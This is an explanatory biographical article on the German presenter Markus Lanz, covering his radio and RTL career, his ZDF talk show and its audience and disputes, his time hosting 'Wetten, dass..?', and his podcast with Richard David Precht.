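# Markus Lanz: his career in radio, television and podcasting

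## How did Markus Lanz get from local radio to national television?

Markus Lanz (born in 1969 in Bruneck, South Tyrol, Italy) is a German-language television presenter, journalist and podcaster. He hosts the talk show "Markus Lanz" on the German public broadcaster ZDF every Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, according to the programme's page (ZDF, *Markus Lanz*). He also has a weekly podcast with the philosopher Richard David Precht. In October 2026, Wenzlick (2026) reported in *Markus Lanz offenbart Krebssorge* on a conversation between the two about cancer.

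### ZDF and RTL

Lanz has worked for two television broadcasters, RTL until 2008 and ZDF since then, and they get their money in different ways.

ZDF is short for Zweites Deutsches Fernsehen, "Second German Television". (The first was ARD, the joint network of Germany's regional public broadcasters, which dates from 1950.) The federal states founded ZDF as an independent non-profit institution, and it went on air on 1 April 1963. It is based in Mainz. Most of its income comes from a fee that households must pay even if they don't own a television. Companies and public institutions also pay the fee, but households on welfare are exempt. In 2026 it is €18.36 a month for an ordinary household. A joint office of ARD, ZDF and the national radio broadcaster Deutschlandradio collected about €8.7 billion in fees in 2025.

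RTL is now Germany's largest private channel and is funded mainly by advertising. It started on 2 January 1984 as RTL plus, an offshoot of Radio Luxemburg's German-language radio programme, and was among the first private channels licensed when Germany opened up its television market. The media group Bertelsmann held 76% of the shares in RTL's listed parent company, RTL Group, in February 2024, according to *RTL*, a reference page on the channel.

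The difference probably matters most to a presenter when something goes wrong. A bad programme on RTL is a problem for RTL and its advertisers. But everyone who pays the fee helps fund ZDF, so even people who never watch a bad programme there can reasonably complain about it.

Lanz joined RTL through its regional programming. The channel broadcasts nationally, but it also has four "regional windows", programmes that are each broadcast to only one part of the country. One of them covers the north.

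### Radio

Lanz finished school in Bruneck in 1988 and did his military service as a radio operator in an alpine division of the Italian army. He then got his first broadcasting job at Radio Holiday, a South Tyrolean station. According to recomm's speaker biography, *Markus Lanz*, the local station where he worked was in his home town and he moved to Germany at 21, which would mean 1990 or early 1991.

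In Germany he first took a vocational course in communications at the Bayerische Akademie für Werbung und Marketing (Bavarian academy for advertising and marketing), which he completed in 1992. Falstaff's *Northern Italy* (2024), a magazine profile, also places his time in Munich after his military service and before Hamburg. Judging by the academy's name, he was preparing for a job in advertising or publicity more than in journalism.

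The journalism came with his next step. Also in 1992, by the usual account, he began a two-year traineeship at Radio Hamburg. The German word is *Volontariat*, and it is a standard way into the profession: the trainee works in a newsroom for a fixed period and learns the job there. (Falstaff's English text has him starting out as a "radio station volunteer", which looks like a mistranslation of *Volontär*, a trainee.)

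Accounts differ on whether Lanz finished his traineeship. The recomm biography suggests that he did, since it has him going on to RTL "after a traineeship". But Lanz told the weekly newspaper Die Zeit in September 2026 that the station threw him out before he could complete it, according to Viply's *Markus Lanz* (2026), an agency report on the interview. He said he was dismissed for "subversive political engagement" involving a song about the nuclear tests that France was then carrying out under President Jacques Chirac. The agency prints the song's title as "F...! Chirac", and its report does not make clear whether Lanz had made the song or only put it on air. RTL's northern service, RTL Nord, was already interested in him, and he now regards the dismissal as "a great piece of luck".

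The dates do not quite fit. Chirac became president in May 1995 and announced the tests that June, so a quarrel about them can hardly have ended a two-year traineeship that began in 1992. Perhaps Lanz started later than his biographers say, or the training took longer than two years, or he is remembering a later job at the station as part of the traineeship. The date of the tests is the most reliable, because it does not depend on anyone's memory of Lanz's career, and it agrees with 1995 as the year he joined RTL. So the year of the move looks sound, but 1992 is less certain. The only source for the reason he moved is Lanz's own account, given some thirty years later.

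### RTL, 1995 to 2008

Lanz joined RTL Nord as a news presenter in 1995. In 1997 he became the main presenter of a regional evening news programme for Schleswig-Holstein, the state between Hamburg and the Danish border. This was almost certainly "Guten Abend RTL" ("Good evening, RTL"), which, according to Viply, he presented for about two years from 1997.

Lanz reached national television with "Explosiv", which Viply describes as a *Boulevardmagazin*, a tabloid-style magazine programme. Viply says he presented it for around ten years after "Guten Abend RTL". Two years on "Guten Abend RTL" and ten on "Explosiv" again do not quite fit between 1997 and his move to ZDF in 2008, so at least one of the figures must be rounded up. A start in 1998 or 1999 would fit, and would mean he presented "Explosiv" for nine or ten years, by far his longest job up to then.

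"Explosiv" had been running for at least six years when Lanz joined. *Barbara Eligmann in den News*, on the listings site Wunschliste, places the presenter Barbara Eligmann on the programme from 1992 and lists it under two titles, "Explosiv – Das Magazin" and "Explosiv Weekend".

The best available description of the stories "Explosiv" ran dates from 2024, when RTL hired Linda Mürtz as a presenter. Aussiedlerbote's *Linda Mürtz* quotes her from the channel's press release as saying that the programme "was and is" always very close to people, to what moves them, what their stories are and what makes them special. She was a new employee praising her programme sixteen years after Lanz had left it, so her statement doesn't establish what a given edition contained in 2003. It is believable enough as a description of the genre, since tabloid magazines of this sort look for human interest and cover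 politics mostly when it has affected someone personally. The programme was still daily in 2024, and Mürtz joined two other presenters, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Linda Mürtz takes over "Explosiv" moderation*.

The Cologne newspaper Express, in *Notfalls gehe ich in die Berge*, counts Lanz among Germany's most successful political talk show hosts and says guests both fear and respect his persistent questioning. Little in the outline of his RTL years suggests he would become this kind of interviewer, although a decade of regular live presenting on a national channel must have been useful practice.

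RTL also tried Lanz out in entertainment. In March 2002 he hosted "Outback", a survival contest in Australia with 13 contestants over 40 days, which Sergej Schmidt won. *Expedition Robinson (Central Europe)*, a reference page on the German-language versions of the Swedish show that English-speaking viewers know as "Survivor", lists "Outback" under "unofficial versions" and gives only one series. Sat.1, another private channel, had made a similar programme in Malaysia in 2000 and dropped plans for a second series. Lanz had therefore briefly hosted a big entertainment format before he joined ZDF, but his main job was still the magazine.

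He says that while he was at RTL he also looked for work behind the camera. He told Die Zeit that he had "always distrusted television" because a programme director's decision to put someone in front of a camera is a "completely arbitrary act". A career behind the scenes seemed to him "more solid and more sustainable". Viply doesn't specify which posts this led to at RTL, but at ZDF he has long produced his own talk show as well as presenting it, according to Falstaff.

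Lanz's first book, *Und plötzlich guckst du bis zum lieben Gott* (roughly "And suddenly you can see all the way up to the good Lord"), was published by Gütersloher Verlagshaus in 2007, near the end of his time at RTL. Subtitled "The two lives of Horst Lichter", it tells the life story of the television cook. Lanz was familiar with stories about one person's experiences from his work on "Explosiv". In 2008, the year he changed channels and began his talk show, he also started presenting a cooking programme for ZDF.

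### "The second-best option"

In the same interview with Die Zeit, Lanz, then 57, said he had never set out to do any of this. "I wanted to become a producer, sit in a studio and make music," he said. "Life had something else in mind for me." He called his television career "the second-best option" and said the question was whether you make your peace with that. He thought changing profession was harder at his age than at 40.

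The remark was widely reported, in headlines blunter than Lanz's own words. The headline at his former employer, RTL (2026), was that the "top talker" had never wanted his job. ntv's *Eigentlich wollte Markus Lanz etwas ganz anderes machen* (2026) was milder: he had actually wanted to do something quite different. Lanz himself said that he does his work "wahnsinnig gerne", a very strong way of saying in German that he enjoys it, but that it was not what he had always wanted to do "at the core of my soul".

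All this coverage comes from one conversation. Abendzeitung's *Markus Lanz* (2026) carries the same agency report as Viply, and Express carries another agency's version with the same quotations. The matching quotations are good evidence that he said this, but they don't show what he wanted in 1990.

Lanz plays the piano and founded a band called W5, which gives some support to the claim that he wanted to be a record producer. But a course in advertising and a newsroom traineeship are odd steps towards that career, and none of his known jobs before 1995 was in music. Radio may have been as near as he could get. If his account of Radio Hamburg is right, a song led to his move from radio to television.

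Lanz still talks about other work he might do. In October 2026 the editor-in-chief of the regional newspaper Südwest Presse interviewed him on stage in Ulm. Lanz said that, if need be, he would be a ski instructor the day after tomorrow, and the newspaper's article *Markus Lanz in Ulm* took its headline from that answer.

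## How did the talk show "Markus Lanz" begin, and how has it changed?

Lanz left RTL for ZDF in 2008 and started two programmes there that year, a cooking show and the talk show "Markus Lanz". The talk show first aired on 3 June 2008 as a summer replacement for ZDF's existing late-night talk show, "Johannes B. Kerner", while Kerner took his break. Lanz presented 29 editions in 2008.

The programme began in 2008 with Lanz as a stand-in for Kerner. It became permanent in 2009, when Kerner left for the private channel Sat.1 and created a gap in the schedule. Either year is therefore defensible as the programme's start, and sources differ. For instance, recomm's speaker biography gives 2008 for Lanz's move to ZDF but has him presenting the talk show only "since 2009".

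The talk show seems to have built up gradually to three evenings a week, although it is usually said to have aired that often since October 2009. Lanz presented 96 editions in 2010, 116 in 2011 and 135 in 2012, and only the 2012 figure looks like a full year of three shows a week, allowing for holidays.

The cooking show was "Lanz kocht!" ("Lanz cooks!"), a weekly programme that has since ended. Lanz was already familiar with the subject from his book on Horst Lichter.

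### How an edition works

Each edition of "Markus Lanz" airs late in the evening and lasts about 75 minutes. The starting time varies. According to *Die häufigsten Gäste bei Lanz*, a report from the news agency dpa (Knauth, 2026), the last edition before the 2026 summer break was due to run from 23:25 to 00:40, and the first one after it was due to start at 22:45. The team usually records the programme a few hours before it airs, in a studio in Hamburg-Altona, though some editions are live. The production company Mhoch2 is credited on the programme.

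Four or five guests sit together in the studio. Lanz introduces each with a short text he writes himself, then questions them largely one at a time. The others can join in, and usually do when two guests, such as a politician and a journalist, have come to talk about the same news story. If a guest is a musician, the conversation may end with a song, with Lanz at the piano.

Most German political talk shows work differently. For *Die Talkshow-Gesellschaft*, a study for the Berlin think tank Das Progressive Zentrum, Fröhlich and Hillje (2020) examined the guest lists of 1,208 editions of six public-service programmes. They describe the standard format as one topic, four to six guests and as much disagreement as possible, and they credit the presenter Sabine Christiansen with establishing it in the late 1990s. Lanz's editions had no titles naming a topic, so they could not sort them by subject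 as they did the others.

The difference matters most to politicians. In a group of six arguing about pensions, a minister can avoid an awkward question and wait for somebody else to start talking. That is harder when the other guests have to wait and the host has perhaps a quarter of an hour for follow-up questions. Much of Lanz's reputation for persistence probably comes from this arrangement as well as from his temperament.

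### An example: 20 October 2026

Some editions now have a single theme. On Tuesday 20 October 2026 it was artificial intelligence. The topics in ZDF's listing, *Markus Lanz vom 20. Oktober 2026* (2026), included the uses of robots and cyberattacks by AI agents, programs that can carry out such attacks on their own.

The four guests were Hans Uszkoreit, an AI researcher; Alena Buyx, a medical ethicist; Christoph Schell, the head of the robot manufacturer KUKA; and Sascha Lobo, a commentator on digital technology. Schell complained at the start that Germans talk much less about progress than about how to regulate it. In a review for the Berliner Morgenpost, *Bei „Markus Lanz“ wird klar, warum die KI-Giganten gerade nach Vater Staat*, Ewald (2026) thought the rest of the evening showed good reason to ask about control.

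The sharpest moment in her account was Lobo's reaction to Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, who had told the American broadcaster NBC that AI could set off events in which up to a billion people die. Lobo said he had struggled to suppress an urge to gag. Lanz did not put the opposing case, as an interviewer often would, but said, "My reflex is: that really infuriates me." Lobo also offered an explanation of why the big AI companies are now calling for the state to step in.

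The guests then disagreed about whether AI is already superintelligent, according to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Ist KI schon superintelligent?* (2026). When Uszkoreit described how fast the technology was developing, Lanz warned of the consequences. He also interrupted a woman, presumably Buyx (the only woman among the four), who was talking about "relatively catastrophic" doom scenarios. Express took the headline of its article, *Als Expertin über „relativ katastrophale Untergangsszenarien“ durch die KI spricht, muss Lanz* (2026), from this interruption.

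In one evening, Lanz lost patience with a warning about AI and gave one of his own. The two are compatible, since someone can think a technology dangerous and still resent hearing so from a founder of Microsoft. But none of the remarks by Lanz that the newspapers picked out was a question. That may reflect reviewers' choices as much as his style, because a good plain question rarely makes a headline. Still, it suggests that he takes part in the discussion more than one would expect from the one-at-a-time format.

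### From celebrities to politics

In its early years the programme mixed politics with new films and books, sport, and people with unusual life stories. The life stories were similar to Lanz's earlier work at RTL. Politicians appeared alongside actors and athletes, and an interview with one politician caused Lanz's biggest dispute, in January 2014.

This was still the case towards the end of the 2010s, though the show was moving towards politics. Fröhlich and Hillje's sample covers March 2017 to March 2020 and includes 417 editions of "Markus Lanz", nearly as many as the 440 from the four big political talk shows combined. They did not count it as a purely political programme, because many guests came from film, literature, music, cabaret or sport and mostly talked about other things. They included it because its political conversations had become more important to public debate in recent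 years. More than a quarter of its political guests came from state politics, compared with 19% on the four big shows, which were centred on Berlin.

ZDF's description of the programme has changed too. In guidelines quoted by Fröhlich and Hillje, the broadcaster described a late-night talk show with "entertaining conversations about current and biographical topics". ZDF's current programme page no longer mentions biographical topics and instead describes "current, socially relevant topics" handled in an entertaining and journalistically sound way.

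The pandemic seems to have sped up the change. In the spring of 2020 the audience was almost 30% larger than in the weeks before the virus arrived, one of the three largest rises among the talk shows. Viewers wanted information, and the programme could supply a lot of it because it was on three nights a week. One of its regular guests was Karl Lauterbach, an epidemiologist and Social Democratic member of parliament. When he became health minister in December 2021, Tagesspiegel ran a satirical column lamenting that "Markus Lanz" and its rival "Anne Will" would lose their favourite guest.

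By then politicians were also making news on the programme. In January 2023 Friedrich Merz, then leader of the opposition and later chancellor, called the sons of some immigrant families "little pashas" on the show. Newspapers, including Tagesspiegel, continued to cover the remark well after the broadcast.

The clearest evidence is the guest list for the 2025/26 season, which ran from late August to mid-July and had 133 editions. The most frequent guest, with 18 appearances, was Elmar Theveßen, the head of ZDF's Washington studio. ZDF pointed out that he often joined by video link for only part of the programme, to comment on the day's events in the United States. Eva Quadbeck, editor-in-chief of the newsroom RedaktionsNetzwerk Deutschland, and Kerstin Münstermann, who runs the parliamentary desk of the Rheinische Post, were next with eleven appearances each. Peter Neumann, a security expert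 and professor in London, and Roderich Kiesewetter, a Christian Democratic politician and former colonel, appeared seven times each. Lauterbach, no longer a minister, returned for five appearances.

Knauth names thirteen people with five or more appearances: nine journalists, three politicians and one academic, but no actors, musicians or athletes. The list exaggerates the programme's move away from entertainment, because an actor comes once, when a film is released, while a Washington correspondent can return whenever there is news about the president. Still, a programme that was mainly about entertainment would be unlikely to produce such a list.

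Fröhlich and Hillje criticised the four big political talk shows for drawing two thirds of their guests from politics or the media and under 9% from science. They thought it made little sense to compare Lanz's guests with these, because he had so many athletes and film people. The comparison would make more sense now, as the programme relies heavily on journalists who explain what politicians are doing. This works well on a busy news day, but viewers repeatedly hear from the same small group in Berlin.

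In the autumn of 2026, the subjects that made the news were almost all political. news.de's overview *Markus Lanz News* lists editions on Vladimir Putin's popularity in eastern Germany, the crisis in the governing coalition, the federal budget, and what a stronger AfD (Alternative for Germany, a far-right party) would mean for Europe. On Sunday 20 September 2026, when Berlin and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern elected their state parliaments, Lanz also presented a special edition on ZDF, outside his usual three evenings. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Markus Lanz gestern* (2026) reviewed it. Chancellor Merz's party, the CDU, did badly in the elections, and calls for him to resign followed. Two days after the elections, Lanz defended Merz on the programme, saying the chancellor's treatment gave him a real sense that something was wrong.

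### The audience

The programme's television audience has changed much less than its content. The table shows the average number of viewers and the market share, which is the percentage of television viewers at the time who were watching "Markus Lanz".

| Year | Editions | Average audience | Market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 29 | 1.32 million | 11.2% |
| 2009 | 53 | 1.26 million | 12.1% |
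| 2010 | 96 | 1.29 million | 10.9% |
| 2011 | 116 | 1.46 million | 12.2% |
| 2012 | 135 | 1.49 million | 13.1% |
| 2013 | 124 | 1.60 million | 14.3% |
| 2014 | 129 | 1.42 million | 12.9% |
| 2015 | 126 | 1.40 million | 12.4% |
| 2016 | 131 | 1.55 million | 13.2% |
| 2017 | 129 | 1.58 million | 13.5% |
| 2018 (part of the year) | 70 | 1.66 million | 13.3% |

Fröhlich and Hillje put the programme's average audience at 1.61 million in 2018, its highest up to then, and 1.4 million in 2019. In the 2025/26 season about 1.5 million people watched each edition on television, some 200,000 more than in the first summer.

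This result is better than it looks. "Anne Will", the most popular of the political talk shows, fell from over 4 million viewers in 2016 to 3.3 million in 2019, and Fröhlich and Hillje describe a long decline across the genre, with Lanz as the exception. His show also starts late in the evening, as does "Maischberger", which had 1.2 million viewers in 2019, so Lanz was ahead of it even in a weak year. The 2025/26 figure also excludes people who streamed the show after its scheduled broadcast.

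Young people never made up much of the audience. Between 2008 and 2013 the programme gained about 280,000 viewers, but only about 30,000 of them were aged 14 to 49. Its market share in that age group was 6.9% in 2013, about half its share among all viewers.

### Disputes

The best-known dispute began in January 2014, when Lanz interviewed Sahra Wagenknecht, then a leading politician of the Left party. He interrupted her repeatedly and asked leading questions, and an online petition called on ZDF to dismiss him. The petition, titled roughly "Get Markus Lanz out of my licence fee!", collected more than 230,000 signatures within a few days.

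About a week after the petition took off, Lanz said he regretted his behaviour, which he called "rustic and even personal". ZDF kept him on. The average audience fell from 1.60 million in 2013 to 1.42 million in 2014. The row may have contributed, but Lanz was also having a difficult time with "Wetten, dass..?" that year, and the two effects can't be separated. By 2016 most of the lost viewers had returned. The petition is better evidence of how many people were annoyed than of how many of them watched the programme, since anyone could sign.

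Two later disputes were about single words or phrases Lanz used. In January 2020, he made a remark about Albanians to Andreas Scheuer, then the transport minister. In April 2022, he used the word "propaganda" during a discussion of Bucha, the town near Kyiv where Russian soldiers had killed hundreds of civilians, but withdrew it at once. Such disputes are a risk when a host improvises for over an hour, three nights a week, though the programme is recorded in advance, which would normally leave some time to reconsider what was said.

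An older complaint concerns who gets invited. Sichert (2018), an AfD member of parliament, counted the politicians who appeared on talk shows in 2018. The Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party made 41% of the appearances on "Markus Lanz", and the Social Democrats made 29%. The AfD had none, although it had won 12.6% of the vote the year before. Sichert was obviously counting on his own party's behalf, but the AfD was underrepresented on talk shows in general. Fröhlich and Hillje cite figures from the trade service Meedia in which the AfD made 13 of about 300 talk-show appearances by politicians in 2018, or roughly 4%.

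Neither count shows why. A guest list records only who came, and Knauth writes of "accepted invitations" when she counts the guests of 2025/26. One reasonable argument is that a fee-funded broadcaster should interview every party in parliament in proportion to its support. The counterargument is that editors should choose guests for what they can contribute to a conversation, which can't be judged from an election result. Zero in a year is still striking, even though a show with four or five chairs and no fixed topic has more freedom in choosing guests than an election debate does.

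In November 2026, Lanz confronted Ines Schwerdtner, the leader of the Left party, about what he regarded as her party's closeness to Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group. Sebastian Fiedler, a Social Democrat who was also in the studio, joined in. *Markus Lanz News* calls it a fierce exchange in which Lanz "took her to task", but the summary leaves out her answer, so the closeness to Hamas is only an accusation here.

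Two editions are too few to establish that Lanz is harder on the left than on the right, though the Schwerdtner interview and the defence of Merz six weeks earlier could give that impression. On 12 November, about a week after that interview, Johannes Winkel, who leads the youth organisation of Merz's party, said on the programme that the government's financial planning was unsustainable. He then had to say whether he was speaking for the chancellor.

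### Praise

Lanz's critics and admirers tend to focus on the same habit: he interrupts guests and presses them for answers. His constant interruptions prompted a petition against him in 2014, but in 2022 reviewers praised him for being tough on politicians. He may have got better at it, but it is also easier to applaud an interviewer for pressing a health minister about a lockdown than for talking over an opposition politician.

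Around the time Lauterbach became minister, Tagesspiegel argued in a commentary that ZDF, whose name means "Second German Television", was really the first, and gave "Markus Lanz", the broadcaster's main late news and its satirical "heute-show" as reasons. In November 2021 Lanz himself received an award for his commitment to Christian values. By the summer of 2026 dpa was calling "Markus Lanz" probably the most discussed talk show on German television, which few would have said in 2008.

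In *Das Phänomen Markus Lanz*, whose subtitle means "A question for every answer", Haider asks how a man who had failed with "Wetten, dass..?" became a respected interviewer. One of the book's headings is "First mocked, then celebrated". RedaktionsNetzwerk Deutschland, in a line the book's sellers use to advertise it, described Lanz as having changed from a windbag into a serious political journalist. Lanz said on a podcast that he would prevent the book if he could.

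## What happened at "Wetten, dass..?", and what else has he presented for ZDF?

The failure Haider has in mind is "Wetten, dass..?" ("Wanna bet?"), ZDF's big Saturday-night entertainment show. Lanz presented it from October 2012 until ZDF took it off the air in December 2014, while continuing his talk show.

### How the show worked

The television presenter Frank Elstner invented the show and hosted the first edition on 14 February 1981. ZDF broadcast it live, usually six to eight times a year, from different cities in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Members of the public claimed they could perform an unlikely feat and then had to prove it. In 1981 five men placed an eight-ton truck on four beer glasses, and DW's *Last bets on for TV show 'Wetten, dass..?'* (2014) also mentions a bet about recognising people by the smell left in their rubber boots. Celebrities sat on a sofa, chatted with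 the host and bet on whether a contestant would succeed. If they guessed wrong, they had to do something mildly humiliating. Pop stars performed in between.

Hosting "Wetten, dass..?" takes different skills from questioning politicians one at a time late in the evening. The host has to make a few minutes of pleasant conversation on a sofa with a Hollywood actor promoting a film, and may also have to present a man outside who is trying to light a cigarette lighter with an excavator.

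"Wetten, dass..?" drew its record audience of 23.42 million on 9 February 1985, according to Berke (2014) in *TV-Nostalgie (33): „Wetten, dass…?“*. Private television had only just started in West Germany, so most households had few other channels. Thomas Gottschalk took over from Elstner in 1987, when the show's market share was still mostly above 60%. He was flashier and cheekier than Elstner, and he stayed until 2011, apart from a break in 1992 and 1993 when Wolfgang Lippert presented nine editions.

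Gottschalk left because of an accident. On 4 December 2010, in Düsseldorf, Samuel Koch, a 23-year-old contestant, tried to jump over oncoming cars on spring-loaded stilts. On the fourth attempt he hit the car, which his father was driving, and his neck injuries left him paralysed. ZDF broke off the live broadcast for the first time in the show's history, according to a 2014 agency report carried by BRF, the German-language broadcaster in Belgium. Gottschalk announced his departure two months later and presented his last regular edition in December 2011.

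### Choosing Lanz

ZDF needed more than a year to find a successor. The comedian Hape Kerkeling, its first choice, turned the job down in November 2011. ZDF named Lanz on 11 March 2012, a few days before its programme director, Thomas Bellut, became director-general. The tabloid Bild reported, in details BRF also carried at the time, that Lanz and Bellut had shaken hands on a three-year contract in a restaurant in Mainz, and that Lanz would present eight shows a year, including a children's edition and a winter one.

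Bellut said Lanz had worked hard on his talk show and would "find his own style". He was praising Lanz's diligence more than his talent for light entertainment, which Lanz had shown little of on television beyond one series of "Outback" ten years earlier. Bellut also promised to modernise "Wetten, dass..?" while keeping its core of exciting bets and interesting guests.

Lanz gave up his cooking programme but kept the talk show. W&V's article *Norbert Himmler* quoted the new programme director, Norbert Himmler, on both. Himmler also ruled out a return for Gottschalk, but Gottschalk came back nine years later.

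### Sixteen editions

Lanz presented his first edition on 6 October 2012 from Düsseldorf, where Koch had his accident, and more than 13 million people watched. The second, from Bremen on 3 November, had over 10 million viewers, according to the South Tyrolean news site stol.it. Before the third, the golfer Martin Kaymer complained that ZDF had withdrawn his invitation in favour of an actor who was promoting a film. ZDF replied that it had wanted Kaymer for the children's bet and regretted his refusal. The comedian Cindy aus Marzahn assisted Lanz until 2013.

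By February 2014 the petition against his talk show had made Lanz the most criticised presenter at ZDF, and critics watched his Saturday show just as closely. ZDF's head of shows, Oliver Fuchs, defended him in an agency report on stol.it. He hoped the "tsunami" of criticism had subsided, said there were no potential successors, and pointed out that ZDF had already booked halls for the first three editions of 2015. He also planned a special winter edition for the coming New Year. The next edition, again from Düsseldorf, had 5.85 million viewers, the show's smallest audience up to then.

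About six weeks later, on 5 April 2014, Lanz said through the closing applause of an edition from Offenburg that the show would return on 4 October with its "last three editions". ZDF's press release reached newsrooms as the programme finished, at about 11 p.m. In it, Himmler said that viewing habits had changed, that the format had lost some of its appeal, and that the effort of such a big show was out of proportion to the response. Gottschalk learned of the decision when a reporter phoned him. "Then I could have driven the thing into the wall myself," he told Spiegel Online, as quoted by BRF.

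The audience that evening had risen to 6.84 million. But the October edition set another low of 5.48 million, by Berke's account, with only two more editions to come. That autumn, the Canadian actor Will Arnett made fun of the show on American television after appearing on it. W&V's *Gibt es ein "Wetten, dass" Revival* mentioned this and added that Lanz had never really matched Gottschalk.

The last edition came from Nuremberg on 13 December 2014, with Koch among the guests. The trade magazine MusikWoche reported about nine million viewers. The talk show "Markus Lanz" and the end of "Wetten, dass..?" drew more viewer reactions in 2014 than any other individual programmes, according to a summary from the broadcaster's supervisory council (ZDF, 2015).

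The Nuremberg show was the 215th edition. Elstner had presented 39, Lippert nine and Gottschalk 151, which leaves 16 for Lanz. (Some lists credit him with only twelve, but then the total doesn't add up.)

### The revivals

ZDF planned a single evening with Gottschalk for his 70th birthday in 2020, but the pandemic delayed it until November 2021. The show did so well that he returned in 2022 and 2023. His farewell in November 2023 had 12.89 million viewers and a 45.8% market share, according to a later stol.it report.

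In January 2026, ZDF Studios (2026), the broadcaster's commercial subsidiary, announced the twins Bill and Tom Kaulitz of the band Tokio Hotel as the new hosts. Their edition was broadcast live from Halle on 5 December 2026 and drew 9.77 million viewers, a market share of 42.3%. Among viewers aged 14 to 49 the share was 63.9%, the show's highest in the ratings archive used for TV Wunschliste's *Im Quoten-Himmel* (2026). It was the most-watched German television show of the year. One of the brothers lost his eyebrows on air, according to Viply's *"Wetten, dass..?" mit Kaulitz* (2026). At the end they said they would not present another edition.

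### The presenter, the format or the viewers?

| Edition | Presenter | Viewers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February 1985 (record) | Elstner | 23.42 million |
| 4 December 2010 (accident) | Gottschalk | just over 8 million |
| 6 October 2012 | Lanz | over 13 million |
| 3 November 2012 | Lanz | over 10 million |
| February 2014 | Lanz | 5.85 million |
| 5 April 2014 | Lanz | 6.84 million |
| 4 October 2014 | Lanz | 5.48 million |
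| 13 December 2014 | Lanz | about 9 million |
| 6 November 2021 | Gottschalk | nearly 14 million |
| 25 November 2023 | Gottschalk | 12.89 million |
| 5 December 2026 | Bill and Tom Kaulitz | 9.77 million |

Most of the decline came before Lanz. The show lost about two thirds of its audience between the 1985 record and the night of the accident in December 2010. The loss then seems to have sped up, from roughly 4% a year before the accident to nearly 10% a year between then and October 2014. This comparison is crude because it rests on three single evenings, one a record high, one a low and one that ZDF cut short.

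The stronger evidence against Lanz is the loss of viewers after his first edition. Over 13 million people still watched the show in October 2012, and two years later more than half of them had stopped. Some had surely tuned in only to see the new host, but a presenter who suited the show would probably have kept more of them.

Changed viewing habits are a weaker explanation for those two years. People had certainly drifted away from television shows since the 1980s, but an episode of the ARD crime series "Tatort" still drew 13.22 million viewers in September 2014, according to ZDF's *Tätigkeitsbericht* (2014), the director-general's report to the supervisory council. The report also describes the arrival of Netflix in Germany as big news, but that came in the same month, five months after ZDF had announced the end of the show.

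Another figure in the same report makes 5.48 million look less disastrous. Two weeks after that edition, ZDF's Saturday gala for the singer Udo Jürgens's 80th birthday led the market with 5.32 million viewers. So even at its low, "Wetten, dass..?" was doing about as well as another big ZDF show on a Saturday night. But it was a very elaborate production for an audience of that size, which makes Himmler's point about effort the more convincing half of his explanation.

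The revivals make it hard to believe that viewers had lost interest in the format for good. But they were rare events, and Lanz could also draw a large audience for a special occasion. His last edition had about 3.5 million more viewers than the one ten weeks earlier, with the same kind of bets. Viewers were probably still willing to watch on special occasions but no longer every month or two, and Lanz didn't give them enough reason to watch regularly.

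Lanz's explanation has changed. On the night of the announcement, he blamed the times, which he thought had become "a bit cold" for family entertainment without cynicism. Years later, at the Greator festival in Cologne, he said the "phantom pain" of Gottschalk's absence was so strong "that we knew it couldn't end well". He added that several other candidates had slipped off "very elegantly into the bushes", according to stol.it. Kerkeling's refusal supports the remark about other candidates. It is harder to believe that everyone knew in advance, given that Lanz took the job and ZDF was booking halls for 2015. But the audience figures do fit the idea that viewers missed Gottschalk, since nearly 14 million watched when he came back.

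### The annual reviews

In 2012, Lanz also took over ZDF's "Menschen" ("People"), an annual review, broadcast since 1982, in which the host talked to guests about the past year. Elstner had developed this programme too, and Gottschalk and Kerkeling had both presented it. Lanz stayed much longer than he did at "Wetten, dass..?", presenting eight editions, the last in 2019.

In 2020 ZDF replaced it with "Markus Lanz – Das Jahr" ("Markus Lanz: The Year"), shown in prime time near the end of the year. Six years after his Saturday show ended, ZDF evidently thought his name would attract viewers. The 2021 edition had about 3.7 million viewers, according to W&V's *Mit Markus Lanz* (2022), more than twice the talk show's usual audience.

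There is no edition in 2026. In November ZDF told dpa that "in view of the dynamics of political and social events" it would rely on regular editions of "Markus Lanz" in the last week before Christmas, as Knauth reported in *Fernsehen* (2026). Those editions will also look back at the year. The explanation is partly reasonable, since a review planned weeks ahead can look dated if a government is in trouble. But a prime-time review takes only one evening and the talk show airs later, so ZDF could presumably have shown both. ZDF did not mention cost or ratings.

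### Documentaries

Lanz has also made documentaries for ZDF. The first notable one, "Sehnsucht Grönland" (roughly "Longing for Greenland"), was about Greenland, where he has been travelling for more than twenty years. It had nearly four million viewers in 2010, according to a Hamburg events listing for his stage show on the same subject. The listing is promotional, but if the figure is right, the film had about three times the average audience of his talk show that year.

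He also takes photographs there, using two cameras and more than half a dozen lenses, one weighing five kilos. He produced a book for National Geographic from about 20,000 pictures, *Grönland – Meine Reisen ans Ende der Welt* ("Greenland: My Journeys to the End of the World"). The listing dates it to 2014, but other sources give 2010, perhaps confusing it with the film.

His more recent documentaries, on Syria in 2025 and the United States in 2026, are closer to the subjects of his talk show.

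## How did the podcast with Richard David Precht begin, and what has it become?

Lanz also talks about politics on "Lanz + Precht", a weekly ZDF podcast that he and the philosopher Richard David Precht began in 2021. In most episodes, the two talk without guests for a little under an hour.

Precht, born in Solingen in 1964, became famous with *Wer bin ich – und wenn ja, wie viele?* ("Who am I – and if so, how many?"), a 2007 introduction to philosophy that sold more than a million copies. Since September 2012 he has also presented the ZDF programme "Precht". According to ZDF's *Precht*, he and prominent guests look for answers to the questions of our time.

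"Precht" lasts 45 minutes and airs six times a year on Sundays, according to its producer, Intersciencefilm. That is four and a half hours a year, compared with about 47 for the weekly podcast. The podcast adds proportionally less to Lanz's airtime, since his talk show alone ran to some 166 hours in the 2025/26 season.

### How it started

The online directory entry for *LANZ & PRECHT* (Lanz and Precht, 2021) gives the podcast's start date as 31 August 2021. That was a Tuesday, and new episodes come out on Fridays, so Lanz and Precht may have released a trailer first and the first full episode on 3 September. The episode numbers support this, since number 245 appeared in mid-May 2026 and counting back one a week puts the first episode on 10 September 2021, only a week later. If the numbering is complete, they have hardly missed a week since, even in summer.

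It is less clear who had the idea. ZDF already employed both men as presenters, and Mhoch2, the production company credited on Lanz's talk show, also works on the podcast, so any of them could have suggested it.

Judging by how it advertises the podcast, ZDF seems to have wanted a weekly exchange between two people who are fond of each other but don't always agree. It may also have hoped to reach people who don't stay up for the talk show, which has never had many young viewers. The timing was good because Germany elected a new parliament on 26 September 2021, about three weeks after the podcast began.

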